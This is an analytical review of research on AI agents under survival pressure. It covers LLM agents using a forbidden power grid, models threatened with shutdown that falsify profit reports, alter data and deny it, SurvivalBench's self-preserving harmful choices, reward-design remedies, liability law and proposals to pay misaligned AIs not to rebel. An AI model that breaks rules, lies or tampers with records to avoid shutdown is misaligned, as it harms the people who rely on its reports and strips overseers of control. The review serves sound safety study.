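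Among 11 older models, scarcity significantly changed the use of the forbidden grid in five. The clearest case was Qwen-2.5-72B, whose four copies used it an average of 31.3 times per simulation when power was scarce and 19.7 times when power was plentiful and nobody needed the grid. Survival pressure can therefore account for only about a third of the harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, even when its agents were running out of power.

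Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to reduce the harm by simulating guilt. After an agent tapped the grid, the software added a sentence to the agent's next prompt about feeling guilty and wanting to put things right. After the agent cooperated, the software added a similar message about satisfaction. When power was scarce, these messages cut Qwen's count to 6.9, and to 3.9 when the agent also kept a memory of its guilt. Putting the same moral and emotional directions in the prompt from the start left the count at 20.8.

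The guilt system's advantage did not hold when power was plentiful. In that condition, the plain directions led to fewer violations on average than the basic guilt system in both models tested (1.8 against 3.6 for Qwen, and 2.7 against 4.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash). The guilt messages are also prompts, and differ from the plain directions mainly in arriving after the act, so an agent cannot plan to break the rule first and make amends later.

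More pressure does not always make agents more hostile. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an arena and varied how much food each needed per turn. The number of trades rose from 11 or 12 at the lowest food requirement to 29 at a medium one, then fell to 8 at the highest in the main series. But the game with the highest requirement ended after 20 turns instead of 60 because the agents starved, so they still traded about twice as often per turn as at the lowest. This weakens Pasichnyk's conclusion that extreme pressure destroys cooperation. Attacks made up roughly one action in ten at both extremes. Most settings had only one run, so even the peak in trading may be due to chance.

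### A threat of dismissal

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, used a threat instead of a budget. They told a model that it was FinBot-7, a financial agent that reads a company's accounts and reports its annual profit to the board. If the company made consecutive losses, the board would decommission FinBot-7 and buy a competitor's product. The accounts showed profits in 2020 and 2021, then losses for the next three years. Lu and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of four models from 2025. The table shows how often each model reported a false profit.

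| Year | Company's result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2021 | Profit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2022 | Loss | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2023 | Loss | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 2024 | Loss | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

Across the four models, 7 of 20 reports were false in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. The agents often changed the original accounts as well. When Lu and colleagues later asked the models whether they had altered any data, GLM-4.5 admitted it and the other three denied it.

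The rise could come from agents covering up earlier false reports. All five reports belong to one conversation, so an agent that had invented a profit for 2022 would have exposed itself by reporting honestly in 2023. This explanation is simpler than growing desperation as dismissal approaches, though the rise fits both. The 20 runs also give only a rough idea of the rates, since a single run changes a model's figure by 20 percentage points.

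The profitable years are a poor comparison because the agent had no losses to hide. A version of the experiment with the same losses but no threat would show how much of the lying the threat caused. The prompt also contained a note, marked as a secret, that nobody would monitor what the agent did to the original data. An agent might read this as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

The threat appeared in the models' reasoning. Before denying everything, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned". Lu and colleagues tried to keep the agents honest by warning them that unfair reporting would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 stopped inventing profits, but Gemini still invented them in all five runs, DeepSeek in four and Qwen in one.

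### What do "inner thoughts" measure?

Lu and colleagues then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 short scenarios in which an AI system faces a crisis such as a better competitor or its owner's bankruptcy. The system can either obey the law and probably be shut down, or save itself by doing harm. The researchers ask each model for two answers, one with the "superficial thoughts" that users will see and another with the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. The table gives results for seven of the 20 models, as percentages of all the scenarios.

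| Model | Harmful choice, answer for users | Harmful choice, "inner" answer | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

A model can have a low rate of harm because it refuses to answer. GPT-oss-120B refused almost every scenario, so its 0.1% rate of harm doesn't show what it would have chosen. Claude Opus 4.1's results are more informative because it answered about two-thirds of the scenarios, and it made the harmful choice in about 4% of those.

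Lu and colleagues interpret the gap between the two answers as a sign that models conceal dangerous intentions. But asking for one answer to show and another to hide invites a contrast, which a model can supply without having a hidden aim. GPT-5-Chat reversed its answers almost perfectly, as a writer might when asked for a respectable character with a dark secret. Qwen3-30B Thinking showed the opposite pattern, giving the harmful answer to users far more often than in private, which by the same interpretation would mean that it was concealing good intentions.

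The study's own follow-up supports this doubt. Lu and colleagues asked three small models for a single answer, with no mention of hidden thoughts:

| Model | Harmful choice, single answer | Harmful choice, answer for users | Harmful choice, "inner" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 16.3% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

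Asking for two answers at least doubled the rate of harmful public answers in every model. A rate of 4% to 8% would still matter in a deployed system, but it is far below the rates of over 50% in the answers that several of the leading models gave as inner thoughts.

The scenarios also favoured the harmful option. Lu and colleagues had another model write them and told it to leave out any bad consequences of that option and to stress that detection was unlikely. In one variation, they removed the two options and let five models propose their own actions in 50 of the scenarios. Between 70% and 94% of the responses were harmful, so the models did not need to be given a harmful option. But the prompt still asked for a hidden answer as well as a public one.

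Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find a model's real thoughts, and they do not claim to have found them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful inner answer, the reasoning it wrote before answering favoured that choice in only about 36% of cases. Lu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to inner thoughts, but the mismatch could equally mean that the "inner thoughts" are unreliable.

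Role-play is still a safety problem. If a company gives a model the role of a threatened employee and access to its accounts, a false report does the same damage whether the model wants to survive or is acting the part. But the difference matters for predicting what the model will do in another role, or with no role.

### A constraint or a wish to continue?

An agent may avoid being stopped because it values the rewards it would lose, as in the survival model. This reason disappears when no future rewards remain. An agent may also avoid being stopped because training gave it a tendency to keep itself going regardless of future rewards. This tendency acts like an extra penalty for ruin that the designer never specified.

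The last round of the coin problem can distinguish an agent that cares only about its final budget from one that also wants to continue. With a budget of 1, the first agent takes the risky coin, but adding a penalty of more than 7 for ruin makes it switch to the safe one. An agent with a strong enough wish to continue would therefore gamble less than the survival model predicts.

None of the experiments on language models makes this comparison cleanly. The Energy Society prompt lists survival as a motivation, so an agent that tries to survive may only be following instructions. Masumori and Ikegami's agents have no stated reward, so there is no reward for a survival term to protect. Masumori and Ikegami argue that the models learned to favour survival from human writing, which is full of people and animals trying to stay alive. That is plausible, but a model that has learned how characters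 in danger behave does not necessarily have the same aim outside the story.

The threatened financial agents fit the survival model poorly. Their job was to report the accounts correctly, which they could not do by inventing profits. One false report might be worthwhile if it made many honest ones possible later, but the agents kept inventing profits in later years. A learned tendency to avoid shutdown would explain this better, and so would playing the part of an employee afraid of losing their job.

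Lu and colleagues also added different messages to their scenarios to see which made the harmful choice more common. With a single answer, a message about the importance of completing the mission raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 8% to 46%, while a message about the model's value to society raised it only to 15%. This would be expected if the model treated survival as a means to finish its task. But the mission message also warned that after shutdown the model would become an "inactive, useless entity", so it also appealed to a wish to continue. In the other two models, the mission message raised the rate by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

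They then found a pattern of activity linked to self-preservation inside the same three models by comparing responses that expressed the trait with responses that did not. They could strengthen or weaken this pattern while a model wrote. Weakening it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.8% to 3.1%, and strengthening it by the same amount raised the rate to 29.2%. The effect on the other two models was about one percentage point in either direction. At stronger settings, more than 30% of Qwen's responses repeated without end. The pattern clearly influences what Qwen writes, but it could just as well represent the theme of self-preservation in a story as the model's own aim.

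These studies all tell an already trained model about a constraint or threat, and none trains a model under one. The survival model is about agents that maximise a reward, whereas a language model told to "maximise your energy" is following an instruction, and often follows it badly. A closer test would train agents on tasks that end at ruin, with some losses larger than the budget, then remove the stopping rule and tell the agents it is gone. Agents that had only been responding to the constraint should go back to the action with the highest expected reward. If they still gave up reward to avoid a shutdown that no longer reduced their reward, training would have given them a preference for continuing to run.

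## Can the principal remove the conflict?

A heavier penalty for the outcome that the principal fears changes nothing when that outcome already ruins the agent, as the assistant example showed, because the cap applies after the designer has set the reward. The heavier penalty matters only when the budget is above 100, and an assistant with that much left already gives the moderate answer in the last round.

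### Paying for safe outcomes

Gains have no cap, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding the outcomes of safer actions. In their Proposition 1, a principal wants to rule out one outcome at a particular budget and round. The principal can change the reward for each outcome but cannot see which action the agent took. If two actions have no outcomes in common, the principal can always succeed by adding a bonus s to each outcome of the action that never produces the bad one. A large enough bonus makes that action the agent's best choice.

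The vague and extreme answers meet this condition. In the last round, with a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the vague answer better for the agent than the extreme one. The user can then never become very dissatisfied, but is worse off on average, because the vague answer is worth only 1 to the user, while the extreme answer was worth 4.5 even with its failures counted in full.

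Jarne Ornia and colleagues add that without the vague answer, the principal could not rule out a very dissatisfied user at low budgets. The moderate and extreme answers can both satisfy the user, so they fail the condition. However, the condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose the principal adds a bonus s of at least 10 to both outcomes of the moderate answer, "dissatisfied" and "satisfied". With a budget of 10 and one round left, the two answers are worth

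- moderate: 0.9 × (10 + s) + 0.1 × (−20 + s) = 7 + s
- extreme: 0.95 × (10 + s) − 0.05 × 10 = 9 + 0.95s

and the moderate answer wins when s is above 40. The same reasoning works in general. The safe action earns the bonus every time, while an action that produces the bad outcome with probability p earns it at most 1 − p of the time. A large enough bonus therefore always favours the safe action, and the principal needs only one action that never produces the bad outcome.

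The drawback is that the principal has to reward the assistant for dissatisfying the user. With a bonus of 50, the assistant earns 30 when the user is dissatisfied. A smaller bonus, given only for "dissatisfied", is enough if it is above 20, but it still turns the loss of 20 into a gain. If that bonus is above 30, the assistant would earn more from a dissatisfied user than from a satisfied one. The table shows how the assistant values each answer in the last round with a budget of 10.

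| Change to the rewards | Vague | Moderate | Extreme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 9 | Extreme |
| "Very dissatisfied" lowered to −1,000 | 1 | 8 | 9 | Extreme |
| Bonus of 10 on "neutral" | 11 | 8 | 9 | Vague |
| Bonus of 50 on "dissatisfied" and "satisfied" | 1 | 57 | 56.5 | Moderate |
| Bonus of 25 on "dissatisfied" only | 1 | 9.5 | 9 | Moderate |

If the principal puts the bonus on both outcomes, the bonus must be larger when disasters are rarer. Suppose the extreme answer failed once in 1,000 times and each failure lost the user 10,000. The answer's true expected reward would be about zero, but the assistant would value it at 9.98. The bonus would then have to exceed 2,980, because the extreme answer would miss the bonus only once in 1,000 times.

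In the proof, the agent receives the bonus for a single round. If it expected to receive the bonus at low budgets in later rounds too, it would have a reason to keep its budget low. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that such mechanisms are hard to design without creating new side effects, such as reward hacking.

### Charging the whole loss

Penalties fail because they are capped, so a designer who can remove the cap doesn't need bonuses. A reward in software is a number, so the designer can subtract the full 100 at the moment of ruin even if the budget was only 10. With the full penalty, the assistant values the vague, moderate and extreme answers in the last round at 1, 7 and 4.5, and gives the moderate one. When the agent has one coin left to choose, it values the risky coin at zero and takes the safe one.

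This also works in earlier rounds if the agent and principal have the same horizon and ruin ends the rewards of both, because their objectives are then identical. The charge depends only on the outcome and the budget, which the principal can already use to set rewards under Proposition 1. The model rules out such a charge by assuming that the agent never counts a loss larger than its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' claim that encouraging other outcomes is "the only option" depends on that assumption, and many designers of software agents are not bound by it.

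Some designers cannot easily make the reward reflect all the harm an agent causes. If the trading program's reward is the change in a real account balance, the account can fall by only £10,000, and the reward leaves out the £15,000 debt unless the designer gets that figure from somewhere else. Harm can also appear after the agent has received its reward. A user who follows an assistant's bad advice may lose money a month after the conversation ends. The designer would then have to predict the harm and lower the reward in advance.

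A fixed charge for ruin is a poor substitute for the real loss. With a charge of λ whenever the user leaves and a budget of 10, the moderate answer is worth 8 − 0.1λ in the last round, and the extreme answer is worth 9 − 0.05λ. The extreme answer is worth more at any charge, because it causes ruin half as often. Once λ passes 160, the assistant switches from the extreme answer to the vague one. To restore the moderate answer, the charge has to reflect the size of the debt, which is 10 when a moderate answer fails and 90 when an extreme one does.

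Full liability doesn't help a principal whose agent is too cautious. If the cost k of replacing a ruined agent is low, the designer could correct this by also crediting the agent, when it is ruined, with the rewards its replacement is likely to earn, minus k. With k at 10 and a budget of 20 or less, the assistant would value the vague answer at 1, the moderate answer at 6 and the extreme answer at 4, not counting later rounds. It would then again choose as the principal wants.

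### How large must a failure penalty be?

Other researchers have studied uncapped penalties, usually to avoid failure altogether. For systems with no randomness, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild conditions, any penalty above some finite size makes the agent avoid failure whenever it can, while doing its task as well as any safe agent could. In practice, though, larger penalties can make learning harder.

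The required penalty can be very large if the agent is short-sighted, because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. In one example, a robot loses 1 per unit of time as it drives along a shelf to the far end, where the losses stop. If it drives off the near end, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it hits the ground. Let τ be the time-scale over which the robot discounts rewards and F the duration of the fall. If crossing the shelf takes five units of time, the penalty for breaking has to exceed

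$$\tau\left(2 - e^{-5/\tau}\right)e^{F/\tau} - \tau.$$

The penalty has to grow exponentially with the delay between the mistake and its punishment. With τ at 1, it is about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit of time and about 295 for one that lasts five.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow random outcomes. They look for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its chance of failure, whatever the rewards for the task. Their answer is

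$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\},$$

where D is the longest time an episode is expected to last and C is roughly the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and D is 10 steps, the penalty is 40 when C is 0.5 and 400 when C is 0.05. The less the agent can influence whether it fails, the larger the penalty has to be. They present this as the exact minimum, but in their own worked example a smaller penalty was sometimes enough. In a test where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava, small penalties left it less safe, and large ones made it slower to learn.

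Both papers aim for what Jarne Ornia and colleagues would call survival-seeking behaviour. The assistant's user would accept some risk of ruin in exchange for better answers, but Massiani and colleagues show that penalties are a poor way to allow a limited amount of risk. In their example, the best policy within the limit takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10 the agent always takes that action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, it has no preference about how often it takes the action. Massiani and colleagues also expect penalties to make performance worse when the agent cannot rule out failure. Setting the penalty equal to the actual loss avoids this problem if the principal, like the assistant's user, wants the highest expected reward and has no separate limit on risk.

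### A larger budget or a longer horizon

Giving the agent more to lose brings its losses closer to the principal's. In the last round, the assistant switches to the moderate answer at a budget of 50, so an assistant with 10 needs another 40. This is the same number as the smallest bonus in the earlier calculation, for a simple reason. If the principal adds a bonus of s to every outcome, the agent counts

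$$\max(-b,\; R + s) = s + \max(-(b+s),\; R),$$

so it ranks its actions as if its budget were b + s.

The two remedies differ when more rounds remain. A larger budget is given once, but a bonus in every round also makes each later round more valuable, so the agent tries harder to survive. Suppose the assistant has a budget of 20 and receives an extra 40 for every answer, with no change to that budget. It then takes only three more rounds to come for the assistant to switch to the vague answer, compared with about 22 without the bonus.

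A larger budget can cause excessive caution too. With 50 rounds left, an assistant with a budget of 10 gives the extreme answer, while one with 20 gives the vague answer. If the principal can replace the assistant for 10, the extreme answer is worth 4 and the vague answer 1, so raising the budget from 10 to 20 leaves the principal 3 worse off in that round. Raising it well above 20 would have produced the moderate answer.

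A larger budget can even cause gambling. With two coins left to choose, an agent takes the safe coin at a budget of 10 but gambles at 11, because it can then lose the first flip and still have 1 left to gamble with. It also gambles on the first flip at budgets of 12 and 13, is indifferent at 14, and takes the safe coin above 14. Lemma 1 guarantees safe behaviour at budgets of 20 or more.

Lengthening the agent's horizon works best at intermediate budgets. At a budget of 35, planning two extra rounds ahead is enough to make the assistant give the moderate answer. At 20 or below, no horizon produces that answer, and a long enough one moves the assistant from the extreme answer to the vague one. This switch lowers the answer's average value from 4.5 to 1 for a user with one question left.

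A principal who knows the odds could choose the right budget or horizon by backward induction. But anyone able to do that calculation could also tell the agent what to do at each budget, unless the agent has information the principal lacks.

### People who cannot pay for the harm they cause

Economists studied the same cap in accident law long before anyone applied it to AI agents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers people and firms that may cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's model, the injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability p(x) of causing harm h. The best choice for society minimises x + p(x)h, but a risk-neutral injurer with assets y minimises

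$$x + p(x)\min(y, h).$$

Injurers with few assets therefore take too little care and take up too many dangerous activities. The minimum of y and h is the same cap as in the clipped reward.

Liability insurance would cover the rest of the harm, but an injurer who cannot pay in full has little reason to buy it. If a person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Shavell proves that such an injurer, if risk neutral, never buys cover voluntarily. The survival-constrained agent is risk neutral about its budget, so it wouldn't buy cover either.

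Compulsory insurance can work if the premium depends on what the injurer does. Suppose that before each answer, the assistant must insure against any loss beyond its budget. In the last round, with a budget of 10, a fair premium is about 1.11 for the moderate answer and 4.74 for the extreme one. These are slightly more than the expected losses beyond the budget, 1 and 4.5, because paying the premium leaves the assistant less money to cover a loss. After paying, it values the two answers at 7 and 4.5, as the user does. If the premium were 3 for either answer, the assistant would still value the extreme one more, by 0.85.

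In this example, the insurer has to know which answer the assistant is about to give, but the principal in the model cannot observe this. Shavell finds that when insurers cannot observe how much care the injurer takes, compulsory full cover can make things worse, because the injurer no longer has even its own assets at stake.

A second remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected losses. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the best requirement is always lower than the harm, because someone who can pay for almost all of the harm already has nearly the right incentives. Similarly, the assistant needs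 a budget of only 50 in the last round to choose correctly, although it could lose 100.

Courts can also make someone else pay, such as an employer. This reduces risk if the other party has assets and can control the injurer. In the trading example, the owner is already liable for the £15,000, which gives the owner a reason to redesign the program. Until that happens, the debt doesn't affect the program's choices. Safety rules require precautions directly, so they don't depend on the injurer's assets, but they work only if the regulator knows which precautions to require. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but not the software agent in the model.

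The economic literature also describes over-caution. An injurer close to bankruptcy may spend too much on safety, because a court could otherwise take that money. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this never happens when precautions reduce only the size of the harm and not its probability. In the survival model, the agent is over-cautious because ruin would cut off its future rewards, so over-caution can occur even when safety uses none of its budget.

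### AI agents that own nothing

An AI agent with no assets is the extreme case of an injurer who cannot pay. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* explains that no jurisdiction recognises AI agents as legal persons, so the law attributes their actions to their owners. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that if the law instead held AI systems responsible for themselves, victims could be left with claims against "assetless AI defendants".

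Several proposals would therefore provide money to cover harm an agent causes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a modern form of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner set aside so that a slave could do business on the owner's behalf. The AI agent's version would be registered capital or insurance. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier register of AI agents, with a surety bond, a financial guarantee against harm, required for the highest tier. The A-corps discussed earlier would also hold assets from which victims could recover damages. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

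Money set aside in this way helps victims whether or not the agent cares about it. According to Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, it changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent has a lasting identity, places a high value on money, and faces a legal system that can credibly take the money away. The agent in the survival model values each unit of its budget, so a bond of 40 would be enough to make an assistant with a budget of 10 give the moderate answer in the last round, if it counted the bond as its own. If the owner posts the bond and the agent's reward doesn't include it, the agent will behave as before.

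Insurers already sell cover for harm caused by AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability also depends on safeguards, such as checks that the agent stays within its limits. This is Shavell's condition that the insurer must be able to observe how much care the insured takes.

### Would risk-averse agents choose better?

In a Forethought proposal, Thornley and MacAskill suggest making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that misaligned systems accept small payments instead of trying to seize power. If a risk-neutral AI thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse AI might accept as little as 10 cents a day, provided it considered payment more likely than a successful rebellion. The proposal doesn't work for an AI that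 is almost certain to win.

Without payments, a misaligned AI has little to lose from a failed rebellion, much like an agent with a low budget near the end of its horizon. Regular payments give it future income that it would lose if it rebelled and failed, so they play the same role as the survival term in the agent's value equation. If the AI is risk-averse, small payments are enough to deter it.

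Risk aversion has mixed effects in the survival model. Suppose the agent values a final budget at its square root, so that a budget of 100 is worth only twice as much as a budget of 25. With a budget of 1 and one coin left, it still takes the risky coin, because the safe coin leaves 2, worth about 1.41, while the risky coin's even chance of 11 is worth about 1.66. A more risk-averse agent would take the safe coin.

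For the assistant, the same square-root rule lowers the last-round switching point from 50 to 30. Between those budgets, the assistant stops gambling, as the principal wants, because a failed moderate answer still leaves some budget and a risk-averse agent gives more weight to avoiding zero. However, as explained earlier, no amount of risk aversion restores the moderate answer at budgets up to 20. Stronger risk aversion moves the assistant to the vague answer, which is worth 6 less to the user than the moderate one. If the agent is already too cautious because ruin would end a long future, risk aversion usually makes the problem worse.

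Training may not produce the intended attitude in every situation either. Developers can safely offer an AI only small gambles, while the dangerous choice may involve enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to be risk-averse when the stakes were low, then tested it on hypothetical choices between cooperating for a modest reward and rebelling for an astronomical one.

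| Training method | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (examples of good choices) | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (changes to the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |

The effect carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and appeared in other models of different sizes and from different developers. The change is large, but a model that still rebels 30% of the time is not a reliable safeguard, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The choices were also imaginary, so the model had no resources to gain or lose, and its answers may differ from what a capable system would do with a real fortune.

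### Unknown odds and other limitations

Most of the remedies depend on simplifying assumptions that Jarne Ornia and colleagues list. Their agent has a single resource, whereas a trading program might be stopped by running out of cash, computing time or its owner's trust. Extra cash would not help if one of the others ran out first. Their agent also plans perfectly. A real system may misjudge what a bonus or charge is worth, so the exact thresholds for the assistant and the coins show what matters but are not settings to copy. Some failures also don't reduce any budget. An assistant could leak a user's private information while the user remained satisfied, and no change to the penalty for ruin would prevent that.

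The assumption that the agent knows the odds matters most for full liability. An assistant that has given ten extreme answers will probably have seen no failures. With no failures to go on, an assistant that estimated the risk from those answers alone would put it at zero, and charging the full 100 for a failure would not change its choice. An insurer relying on the same ten answers would also set the premium too low.

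*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learning agent that sees a new situation each round and either does nothing, which earns zero, or carries out a task that can earn a limited amount but lose any amount. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region, where the evidence so far does not establish that acting would be harmful. The paper proves that the agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, provided that similar situations have similar rewards and each situation is drawn independently. Doing nothing, like the vague answer, has to be available and safe. However, the agent has no budget, so a large loss lowers its total but never stops it from playing the next round.
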